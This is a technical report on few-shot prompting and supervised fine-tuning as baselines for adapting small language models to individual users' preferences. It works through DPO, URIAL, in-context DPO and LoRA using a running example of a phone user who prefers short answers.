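# Few-shot prompting and supervised fine-tuning as baselines for aligning small language models with user preferences

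## What it means to adapt a small model to user preferences

Few-shot prompting and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) are the two simplest ways to get a language model to answer as its users would like. A language model is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It generates text by picking one token at a time. Few-shot prompting, also known as in-context learning, puts a few examples before the user's question and doesn't change the network's weights, the numbers set during training. SFT changes the weights to make a given set of answers more probable.

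Research papers mostly use few-shot prompting and supervised fine-tuning as baselines, which are simpler methods run on the same problem to show what a new method adds. The new method is usually some form of preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers people chose over those they rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form, DPO. Running the baselines carelessly, or giving them less information than the new method gets, will make the new method look better than it is.

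### Small models and their uses

Researchers disagree on what counts as a small language model. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile app, puts the usual limit at 3 billion parameters (weights). *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports published limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion, along with definitions based instead on whether the model runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware. Below, "small language model" means one with up to about 3 billion parameters, and results from models with 7 to 13 billion are labeled with the model's size.

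*On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the largest models now exceed 400 billion parameters and need several high-end processors to answer a question. In practice, users therefore have to send their text to someone else's server. A model of 1 or 3 billion parameters can run on a phone, so private messages stay on the device, the service provider pays for less computing, and the app works without a network connection. Meta cites these advantages when it promotes the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of its Llama 3.2 model for personalised applications. Privacy matters more than usual when the task is to learn someone's preferences, because a record of which answers a person likes is itself personal data.

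Small models are less reliable than large ones. *Less Is More* describes small models that wrap structured output in stray formatting, translate labels that should have stayed in English, or stop in the middle of a token. An adaptation method for such a model therefore has to teach it the user's preferences without weakening abilities that were already unreliable.

### Base models, instruct models and the data that changes them

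A base model has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. It has no particular tendency to answer questions, since in ordinary text a question may just as well lead to another question. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, gave base models a prompt containing only an instruction and a space for the answer. Nearly 24% of the outputs from the base version of Llama 3.2 1B were unusable because the model either produced unrequested code or ran on until it hit the length limit. For EuroLLM 1.7B, a model built for European languages, 37% were unusable.

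An instruct model is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions. Developers usually start with SFT on instructions and good answers, and many then add preference training. Llama 3.2 1B exists in both versions, which share an architecture and tokenizer (*Alignment is Localized*, 2025) and so differ only in their weights. Published descriptions of how the Instruct version was trained do not quite match. *Alignment is Localized* attributes it to supervised fine-tuning, while Ponce and Etchegoyhen say that the Llama instruct models also went through preference training and the EuroLLM ones did not. A researcher who starts with an instruct model may therefore be building on somebody else's preference optimisation without saying so or knowing it.

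The training data come in two forms. A demonstration is a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread dough rise?" One answer is, "Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off gas, which puffs it up." The other takes three paragraphs and covers fermentation, gluten and oven temperature. Both are correct. If a user marks the one-sentence answer as preferred, the prompt and the two answers form a preference pair.

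Rafailov and colleagues say the field moved towards preference data because judgements of which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Discarding the rejected answer turns a preference pair into a demonstration, but the reverse requires a new answer and a new judgement. SFT baselines in preference research depend on the first conversion, which lets them train on the same data as the method they are compared with, without the rejected answers.

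### Everyone's preferences, a group's, or one person's

Standard preference data contain a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, but no information about the person who chose between them. A model trained on these data learns one preference for all users. This is often what a developer wants. Almost everyone prefers true answers to false ones and clear answers to garbled ones, so pooling many people's judgements on these points gives more evidence about which answer is better.

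A model that does not know who is asking cannot consistently satisfy users who want opposite things. Suppose two users ask the same question about bread dough, and one wants a single sentence while the other wants three paragraphs. The model must treat the two requests alike. If it gives the short answer with probability $p$, it satisfies the first user a fraction $p$ of the time and the second a fraction $1-p$, so the average across the two users is one half whatever $p$ is. Training on more of their choices will not help, because the choices contradict each other. Both users might tolerate a medium-length answer, but neither asked for one.

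A single model can't satisfy users with conflicting preferences, even when one preference is more common. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines that 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. A model that is direct with probability $p$ pleases a share $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$ of its users on average. This share is highest at $p = 1$, where the model is always direct and 40% of users always get the wrong style. The percentages are an illustration in a position paper, but researchers have built the same conflict into experiments. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) created simulated users who want either concise or verbose reviews of films and books, because no method that learns one preference for the whole population can serve both groups.

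The limit applies to a model with no information about the user. If the prompt includes some, the same weights can give the short answer to one person and the long answer to the other. To train such a model, Singh and colleagues only had to add an identifier to the data for whoever made each choice, so that one person's choices stay together. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the change in target as a move from which answer is better on average to which is better for a specific user, and lists tone, verbosity and formality among the ways users' preferences differ.

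Groups are a separate target, because their members disagree with one another and a model can be asked to reproduce the disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write one version of this aim as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer and $g$ a group. In words: the model $M$ should give each answer about as often as the humans $H$ in that group do. If 80% of a group would choose option A in a survey, the model speaking for that group should choose A about 80% of the time. A model that always chose A would have found the group's favourite answer and missed a fifth of its members.

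Success on one of these targets does not ensure success on another. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures correctly predicts that half of the whole population chooses A, but is wrong by 60 percentage points on each group. A perfect prediction of one member's choices would also provide little evidence of how the rest of the group divides.

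It is an open question whether adapting a model to individual users improves results. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised baselines on one benchmark. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, calls the evidence mixed, since other studies find that non-personalised baselines often match or beat personalised methods. Both findings could hold if users disagree much more in some datasets than in others. Where users mostly agree, personalisation can add little, and spreading the data thinly over individuals may make results worse.

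### The ladder of methods

The rest of this report compares the methods using the example of a 1-billion-parameter model that runs on a phone. Its user has read two answers to each of eight questions and marked the one she prefers each time. She likes short answers in plain words but has never told the model this.

Singh and colleagues treat $N$ labelled pairs as an $N$-bit description of a user, which can distinguish up to $2^N$ kinds of user, or 256 for eight pairs. If a user picks the shorter answer in all eight pairs, chance is a poor explanation, since random choices would produce that result only once in 256 tries on average. The reason for the user's choices is much harder to determine. If the shorter answer was also the more plainly worded one in every pair, a user who cares about length and a user who cares about vocabulary would make the same choices, and no method could tell them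 apart from those choices alone.

There are four standard things to do with her eight pairs, and papers tend to report them in this order:

| Method | What it uses from the eight pairs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Few-shot prompting | The pairs, or only the preferred answers, placed before each new question | Unchanged |
| SFT on preferred answers | The eight preferred answers | Changed |
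| Preference optimisation | The eight preferred and the eight rejected answers | Changed |

Rafailov and colleagues ran this sequence on a true base model, Pythia-2.8B, for single-turn dialogue. They prompted it with two examples, fine-tuned it on the preferred answers from a public dataset of 170,000 dialogues, and then applied DPO to the fine-tuned model. *YNTP-100* (2025), a benchmark built around 100 individual people, does much the same for each person's own style. Even its simplest baseline, a zero-shot prompt, includes a short description of the user. Such comparisons predate DPO. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, compared its preference-trained models with a prompted GPT-3 and a supervised model. People preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter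 GPT-3.

A few-shot baseline lets a reader separate the benefit of having the user's preference data from the benefit of training on it. As an invented example, suppose a model gives the user the answer she wants 50% of the time with a plain prompt, 75% with her eight pairs in the prompt, and 80% after a new method trains it on the same pairs. The method's result is 30 points above the plain prompt, but 25 of those points came from having her choices in the prompt, and training added the other 5.

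SFT on the preferred answers shows what training achieves without the rejected ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls fine-tuning on instructions the simplest method for adapting a model to a desired range of tasks. SFT also needs no theory of preference. In the running case, it raises the probability of the eight short answers the user preferred and never trains on the long answers she disliked. If preference optimisation on the same eight pairs does better, the natural explanation is that the rejected answers gave useful information.

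The inference has a gap because SFT is usually the first stage of preference optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues started DPO from the model they had fine-tuned on the preferred answers, so the DPO model had received more training as well as different data. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) uses a cleaner design, comparing SFT alone, DPO alone, and DPO after SFT on a model the size of GPT-2.

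Moving from few-shot prompting to SFT also changes more than one thing. A prompt can show the model both answers in each pair, while SFT uses only one. After SFT on the eight answers, the examples are no longer in the input and affect the model only through its weights. Eight answers are also a very small training set. Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, warn that naive fine-tuning on scarce data risks overfitting, where a model memorises its examples, and forgetting, where it loses abilities it had before.

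Training on many users, with examples of each user's choices in the input, avoids much of this. When the training is SFT on the preferred answers, it is context-conditioned SFT, and it teaches the model to use such examples from users it wasn't trained on. Singh and colleagues use it as a baseline, which they call few-shot Pref-FT. Their own method, FSPO, takes the same kind of input but trains with preference optimisation, so it also learns from the rejected answers. With either method, our user's eight pairs would go into the prompt, and the model would not be trained on her data. Unlike SFT on one person's answers, however, context-conditioned SFT needs data from many other users.

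### Where the comparison starts

In many published comparisons of small models, the starting point is an instruct model. Singh and colleagues call Llama 3.2 3B Instruct their "base model". *POPI* (2025), another personalisation method, starts from the same model, and *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) also reports results on it. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) starts from an intermediate stage of training, applying DPO only to models that have already had SFT on instructions, including OLMo-2-1B-SFT and SmolLM-2-1.7B-SFT.

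There are good practical reasons for this, since nobody would release a phone assistant that answers a question with stray computer code. But it changes what each rung measures. With the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, a few examples in the prompt must both get the model to answer at all and show it that this user likes short, plain answers. The Instruct version already answers competently without examples, so they only need to convey the user's preference. But the developer's training has already given the model a default answer length and style, which eight pairs from one user have to counteract.

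## Few-shot prompting: adapting through examples in the prompt

The simplest way to counteract a model's default style is to show it the user's own choices every time she asks a question. In few-shot prompting, the model writes its answer $y$ by sampling from

$$p_\theta(y \mid c, x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the new question, $c$ is the text of the examples, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already written, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A plain prompt uses the same formula without $c$. Since $\theta$ is the same in both cases, the whole effect of the method is the difference that $c$ makes to these probabilities.

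The adaptation lasts only while the examples stay in the input, and removing them restores the model's original behavior. Han (2023) points out in *In-Context Alignment* that one server can therefore handle requests with different preferences in the same batch, and that a developer can read the examples used for any answer.

### Why a few examples can be enough

Most language models are transformers, which use a step called attention to combine information from earlier tokens when they predict the next one. Song, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO*, draw on an approximation of this step that gives the examples a term of their own. Let $q$ be the vector the layer computes for the next token, and let $W_K$ and $W_V$ be two of the layer's weight matrices. Without the normalisation that real attention applies, the output is

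$$\big(W_V x\,(W_K x)^\top + W_V c\,(W_K c)^\top\big)\,q.$$

The first term is what the layer would compute from the question alone. The second comes from the examples and adds to the first as a weight update would. The examples therefore act somewhat like a temporary change to the weights. However, real models do normalise, so this is an analogy and not a proof that prompting equals training.

Aligning a base model may require only small changes to its output. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared each token in answers from the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base model's predictions at the same point. The chat model's token was the base model's most probable choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences clustered near the start of answers and in words that set the tone or structure, such as "However"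 and "Thank". If alignment training mostly changes style, examples that display a style could have much of the same effect. The test favors the base model, though, because at each step the base model is given the chat model's answer so far instead of its own.

### Building the prompt

With only eight pairs, a developer can include them all in the prompt. With a larger collection, the developer has to choose between random examples, a fixed set written by hand, and retrieval, which looks up the examples whose questions most resemble the new one.

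The layout comes next. A model can only tell a preferred answer from a rejected one by labels in the text. Here is the phone user's prompt written both ways:

| Part of the prompt | As demonstrations | As preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First question | Why does bread dough rise? | Why does bread dough rise? |
| Answer she chose | Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off gas, which puffs it up. | The same sentence, with the label "preferred answer" |
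| Answer she rejected | Left out | Three paragraphs on fermentation, gluten and oven temperature, with the label "less preferred answer" |
| Other seven questions | Same layout | Same layout |
| New question | Why do onions make you cry? | Why do onions make you cry? |
| Label after which the model writes | "Answer" | "Preferred answer" |

The labels for the pairs follow *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (Gao and Das, 2024). Using pairs makes the prompt much longer. If each question takes 10 tokens, each short answer 20 and each long answer 250, the eight demonstrations take 240 tokens and the eight pairs take 2,240. Nearly 90% of the prompt with pairs is then long answers, which this user dislikes, and only the labels mark them as something to avoid.

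Han's recipe for Llama-2-13B illustrates the remaining choices. The model could read 4,096 tokens at once (its context window). Han allowed up to 3,000 tokens of examples, leaving about 1,000 for the answer, and skipped any example longer than 500 tokens. Han put the most relevant examples last, next to the new question. Generation stopped if the model began to write another question, which base models tend to do after reading a list of questions and answers.

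Finally, the developer chooses a decoding rule, which turns the model's probabilities into tokens. A temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T=1$ the probabilities don't change, and near $T=0$ the model always picks the most probable token. Top-p sampling keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it takes for their probabilities to add up to $p$. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Han used a temperature of 0.7, and Lin and colleagues used 0.

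### Retrieved examples and fixed examples

In Han's experiment, the retrieval system searched 9,716 questions from a public collection, each with an answer written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 compared the answers of base Llama-2-13B with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Llama-2-13B won 11.4% of the comparisons with a plain prompt, 62.9% with random examples and 78.4% with an average of 9.4 retrieved examples. Random examples alone therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain.

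Later evidence on retrieval is mixed. Song and colleagues found that it roughly doubled the score of the original LLaMA-7B but raised that of Mistral-7B, a stronger base model, by only about 3%. Gao and Das found no significant difference in results between retrieved and random examples. Their examples for each test came from a single forum, so even random ones were probably close to the question in topic and tone. The phone user's eight pairs also all come from one person, and her preference for short answers doesn't depend on the topic, so retrieval may not help her much.

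Lin and colleagues instead used the same three examples for every question. Their method, URIAL, also includes instructions to be helpful, honest and polite, and the whole prompt takes 1,011 tokens. They rewrote the example answers to open with a friendly restatement of the question, continue with a numbered list where suitable, and close with a summary. Unlike a prompt with retrieved examples, this prompt is the same for every question, so a system can process it once and reuse the stored result.

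OpenAI models scored the responses of base Llama-2-7B from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Its average was 2.90 with a plain prompt, 3.18 with ordinary examples, 3.72 with retrieved examples and 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for the chat version of the model. More than half of URIAL's lead over retrieved examples came from safety, where it scored 4.29 against 2.17. One of URIAL's three examples shows a refusal to give the best way to torture a friend, which the model can imitate on the safety questions.

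URIAL showed that base models can act as assistants without further training. As a baseline for personalisation, it is flawed because it gives everyone the same style, so a study of individual preferences needs examples from each user. URIAL's style, with its friendly opening, list and closing summary, is close to the opposite of what the phone user wants.

### Which parts of the prompt matter

*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li et al., 2024) tested every combination of URIAL's three parts: rules, examples, and markers that separate questions from answers. With none of the three, Llama-2-7B scored 1.91 out of 5. Rules and markers without examples raised the score to 3.25, while examples alone raised it to 4.28. Using all three gave a slightly lower score of 4.19. The 7B model's lowest score with examples was higher than the 70B model's highest score without them.

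Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, also found that the rules made little difference, this time on Mistral-7B-v0.2. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. They then tampered with the examples themselves, using either URIAL's three or those plus three more. These are the scores for the first turn:

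| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
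| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct questions and answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

Pairing the example questions with wrong answers lowers scores sharply. Moving each answer to a neighbouring question cut Llama-3.1-8B's score with six examples from 7.81 to 2.13, far below its score with no examples. Earlier research on classification found that random labels did little harm, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that open-ended answering works differently. The direction of the fall is more dependable than its size, since the same change lowered Mistral-7B-v0.2's score only from 7.43 to 5.59.

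With three examples, answers alone worked almost as well as examples with both questions and answers. The models seem to have picked up what a good answer looks like mostly from the answers. This suits a user whose preference is about length and wording. But when the prompt includes questions, they must match the answers, so an app that saves a user's choices must keep each answer with its question.

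Decoding settings affect the score nearly as much as URIAL does. At temperature 0 and with a repetition penalty of 1.15, the settings Lin and colleagues used, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. (The table gives 6.52 for the same model because GPT-4's scores vary a little between runs.) The base model's score depended heavily on temperature without examples, but nearly all settings gave similar results with URIAL. The instruct version's scores varied even less. Comparing URIAL with a plain prompt at a high temperature therefore overstates the benefit of the examples, since better settings would have brought some of the improvement without them.

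More examples help only up to a point. When Zhao and colleagues added random examples from SkillMix, a carefully built set of 4,000 questions and answers, first-turn scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. With more than 100, Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse. Lin and colleagues had found little overall benefit in going from three examples to eight, but the examples they added covered other tasks, such as mathematics and poetry, and mainly improved safety.

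Choosing examples well can replace adding more. Zhao and colleagues tried each of 100 candidates as a fourth example after URIAL's three and kept the one with the best MT-Bench result. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more examples found the same way raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the instruct version. Because the examples were chosen by their MT-Bench results, some of this gain could come from tuning to the test. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark, the win rate rose from 7.28% to 8.61% with the first added example, then fell to 8.19% with all three. To run such a search, the phone user would have to set aside some of her eight pairs to test the candidates on.

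### Putting rejected answers in the prompt

If the prompt's examples contain only short answers, that could mean that the user prefers brevity or that her questions happened to be easy. A rejected long answer to the same question rules out the second explanation, so it is worth including alongside the preferred short one.

Gao and Das tested this on GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all much larger than a phone model. Their prompts paired high-rated and low-rated answers from a cooking forum and Reddit, and one version also asked the model to describe what set the preferred answers apart before writing its own. On Reddit questions, ChatGPT beat its own plain-prompt answers about 64% of the time with two ordinary examples and 76% of the time with pairs and the analysis step. The advantage over ordinary examples held for prompts of similar length. Rejected answers that the model had generated itself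 worked about as well as low-rated human ones, which would be convenient on a phone because the assistant's default answer could serve as the rejected one. However, the votes measure popularity rather than one person's taste.

Evidence from small models is less encouraging. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Reward models score answers instead of writing them, and these were trained to predict which of two answers a simulated user would choose, given four of that user's earlier choices. On three datasets, the version built on Llama 3.2 1B predicted 51.9%, 60.1% and 56.0% of choices correctly. A model with no information about the user got 49.9%, 58.5% and 50.0%, and guessing would get about 50%.

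To test whether the models used the labels, Wang and colleagues swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the example pairs, keeping only cases where the swap should reverse the correct prediction. On average, the models changed only 14.05% of the predictions they had got right before the swap. A long instruction to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help the 0.5-billion-parameter model. It raised the share of changed predictions from 6.8% to 9.0% on one dataset but cut it from 20.8% to 8.2% on another.

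The models did use the examples. On one dataset, adding them raised the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on its training data from 49.6% to 99.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in a user's history. An ordinary instruct model won't have learned such shortcuts, but it also hasn't been trained to read preference pairs, so the result suggests a risk for few-shot prompting without measuring it directly. Researchers could run the same check on their own baseline by swapping the labels on the phone user's eight pairs. If the answers don't get longer, the model is not using her choices.

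### In-context DPO

Song and colleagues use examples to choose between answers as well as to write them. Their method, In-context DPO, starts from the equation behind DPO, which links a reward $r$ to the model $\pi^*$ that training for that reward would produce and to the model $\pi_0$ from before training:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the question, so it cannot affect which of several answers to that question ranks highest. The best answer is the one whose probability training has raised the most. Song and colleagues skip the training and let the model with examples in its prompt stand in for $\pi^*$. With $\pi$ for the unchanged model, the score of an answer is

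$$S(c,x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid c,x) - \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

By default, the model is given two examples, generates three candidate answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose a stock answer has a log probability of −25 with the examples and −28 without them, while a short, plain answer has −30 with them and −42 without. The stock answer is more probable in both cases, but the examples raise its log probability by only 3, compared with 12 for the plain answer. The plain answer therefore scores higher and is returned.

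A second version also uses the rejected answers. It replaces $\pi(y \mid x)$ with the model's probability of $y$ when the prompt includes rejected answers and an instruction to be offensive, harmful, unhelpful or misleading. For the phone user, a developer would have to change that instruction to ask for long and technical answers.

Song and colleagues tested In-context DPO on three base models of 7 billion parameters, using dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and scored the answers with a separate reward model. For Llama-2-7B, the average reward was −30.7 with a plain prompt, 57.0 with ordinary few-shot prompting, 62.3 with In-context DPO and 63.7 with the version that uses rejected answers. Across the three models, ordinary few-shot prompting achieved 88–94% of In-context DPO's gain over a plain prompt. Picking one of three candidates at random did about as well as generating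 a single answer, so the remaining gain came from scoring the candidates, not from generating more of them.

The source of the examples mattered far more. The demonstrations in these tests were answers by Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained on preferences. When Song and colleagues used the original dataset's answers instead, the score for Llama-2-7B fell from 62.3 to −16.1, and Mistral-7B did no better than with a plain prompt. The method therefore avoids training the prompted model but benefits from the preference training of the model that wrote the examples.

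Whether In-context DPO is a fairer baseline than plain examples depends on the claim under test. If the claim is that a training method gains from rejected answers, a prompt with only preferred answers provides less information than the method uses. The second version of In-context DPO corrects this, but so would including both answers of each pair in an ordinary prompt, with much less computation. In-context DPO generates three answers and then scores each in a second context, whereas a trained model usually generates only one. A fair comparison would let the trained model generate three answers and give it a way to choose between them, or at least report the extra computation.

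In Song and colleagues' own comparison, basic in-context DPO beat SFT on two of the three models and lost to DPO on all three. With rejected answers and retrieval added, it beat both SFT and DPO on all three. Each prompt held only two examples, but retrieval could choose them from a large pool, which someone with eight pairs would not have. The method also did worst on the smallest model they tried, TinyLlama-1.1B. Plain examples are the better default for small models because they separate the benefit of the user's data from that of a clever selection rule. In-context DPO is a useful second baseline for testing a claim that training is necessary.

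### Where prompting breaks down

Single-turn examples can make a model worse at answering follow-up questions. Zhao and colleagues found that second-turn scores on MT-Bench kept falling as they added single-turn examples, eventually dropping below those of the base model with no examples. They think the model copies the one-question format too closely. Extending URIAL's three examples to two turns raised the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the instruct version's 7.73. All eight of the phone user's pairs are single questions, so a prompt made from them doesn't show how she likes follow-ups handled.

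The layout can also confuse the model. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B responded to a bare question with repetitive, meaningless text, and the 70B version, given rules without markers, wrote only a few words on average. Developers train instruct models on a particular conversation format, so examples must appear either as earlier exchanges in that format or as text within a single message. Gao and Das used earlier exchanges for ChatGPT and GPT-4, and before each answer they placed a system message requesting a top-rated or low-rated reply. If a small model ignored those messages, the answers the user disliked would look like its own normal replies.

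Long prompts use up the context window and slow the model down. Zhao and colleagues could fit about 50 SkillMix examples into the 32,000-token window of Mistral-7B-v0.2 and over 200 into the 128,000-token window of Llama-3.1-8B. Scores level off well before that, so space is mainly a problem for older models and for pairs with long rejected answers. In *Take Off the Training Wheels!*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) sped up models of 7 and 13 billion parameters by removing the examples after the model had written ten tokens and keeping some of the internal states computed from them. They report speeds up to 5.45 times those of ordinary few-shot prompting, with better answers. Length could be harder to preserve this way than tone, since the model stops writing long after the tenth token.

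A model may also follow a preference where it doesn't apply. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of 1,227 pairs of situations, gives models a user's preference that applies to only one situation in each pair. The eight models it tested applied the preference in both situations in 71.0–92.0% of cases and wrote suitable answers to both in only 3.6–18.3%. The phone user might want one sentence about bread dough but a full explanation of a medical result, and eight examples of short answers would not show the model that the two call for different lengths.

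Some recent work leaves the pairs out of the prompt. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses each choice between two answers to select the next prompt from a ready-made set, in which each prompt describes a persona. In its test, the personas were six teaching styles, and language models simulated the students. Compared with showing random pairs of styles, the method removed 44–48% of the avoidable loss in answer quality for students and topics not used during development. A phone assistant could use eight such choices to select a prompt asking for short, plain answers. The prompt would stay short and the model would not have to interpret the pairs, but the user could only get a style that someone had already written down.

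## Supervised fine-tuning: adapting by changing the weights

With few-shot prompting, the model has to process the user's examples again before every answer. The simplest form of SFT trains the model on those examples once, so the prompt then needs to contain only the phone user's new question.

### The loss and one training step

Training needs a number that measures how far the model is from giving the desired answer. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, SFT uses the negative log-likelihood:

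$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This loss is zero when the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities shrink. Pretraining computes the loss over every token of a text, while SFT computes it over only the answer tokens, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Training code does this by masking the prompt. The model still receives the question as input, but its predictions of the question's tokens are left out of the loss. Without the mask, part of each update would train the model to write questions like the user's.

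Take a very short answer to the question about bread dough, "Trapped gas", and treat it as three tokens: "Trapped", "gas" and the marker that ends the answer. At each position, the model gives every possible token $k$ a score $z_k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. The derivative of the loss with respect to a score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y_t],$$

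where the last term is 1 for the token in the answer and 0 for all others. Gradient descent moves each score against its derivative, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. The score of the answer's token therefore rises, and the other scores fall, most of all those of the likeliest alternatives.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there is only one alternative token at each position. One step with a learning rate of 0.5, applied directly to the scores, has this effect (figures rounded):

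| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Rise in its score relative to the alternative | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trapped" | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.03 |
| "gas" | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| End marker | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.54 |
| Whole answer | 0.010 | 4.61 | | 0.048 | 3.04 |

The probability of the whole answer rises from 1% to 4.8%. The end marker gets the largest update because the model gave it the lowest probability. This token matters a lot for a user who likes short answers, because a model that writes "Trapped gas" and then continues for three paragraphs has not learned her preference. If a developer leaves the end marker out of the loss, the model misses much of what it could learn from her choices.

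In a real model, the scores depend on the weights, so the derivative passes back through the layers to every weight being trained. Each weight affects many predictions, so a training step on the answer about bread dough also changes the model's answers about onions. Through this effect, SFT can carry a style over to new questions, but it can also damage other abilities.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

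Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient. With the gradient itself, that adds 3 billion numbers to memory for a model with 1 billion parameters. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, note that memory, rather than computing power, often limits fine-tuning.

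Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains far fewer numbers. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, then $B$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns. The rank $r$ is small. For example, *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses 8. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which hold $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ numbers, compared with $n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}$ in $W_0$. Together, the trained matrices make up an adapter.

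Suppose a model has 16 layers, each with four attention matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 and three larger matrices of 2,048 by 8,192. These matrices hold 1.07 billion weights in total. With $r = 8$, LoRA adds 32,768 numbers for each attention matrix and 81,920 for each larger one, or about 6.0 million in all, which is 0.56% of the weights. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes 12 megabytes and a fully fine-tuned copy of the model takes 2.1 gigabytes. For a thousand users, the adapters take 12 gigabytes and the full copies take 2.1 terabytes.

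*A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge et al., 2024) calls the added matrices "pluggable" because a system can attach them to the shared model or remove them. On a phone with one user, the developer can instead add $BA$ to $W_0$ permanently. The merged matrix is the same size as the original, so the model runs no slower. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, claims this as an advantage over earlier kinds of adapter.

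*LoRA* also found that adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on four models, from RoBERTa and GPT-2 up to GPT-3. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) later found mixed results in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, which trained more than 1,000 models from base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning did better on mathematics that required reasoning, while LoRA had a small average advantage on open-ended questions.

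But LoRA got less training than full fine-tuning. With 1,000 examples and ten passes through the data, full fine-tuning made about 310 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, while LoRA made about 80 at $2 \times 10^{-6}$. Harada and colleagues chose both settings after a search on Llama 3 8B. The LoRA models may still have kept or lost particular abilities only because training changed them less.

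### Three procedures with one name

The term "SFT" covers at least three different procedures, and a results table may list it without indicating whose answers the model trained on or whether the model could tell the users apart.

Pooled SFT trains one model on everybody's preferred answers, with no record of who chose them. Rafailov and colleagues used this kind of SFT as a baseline.

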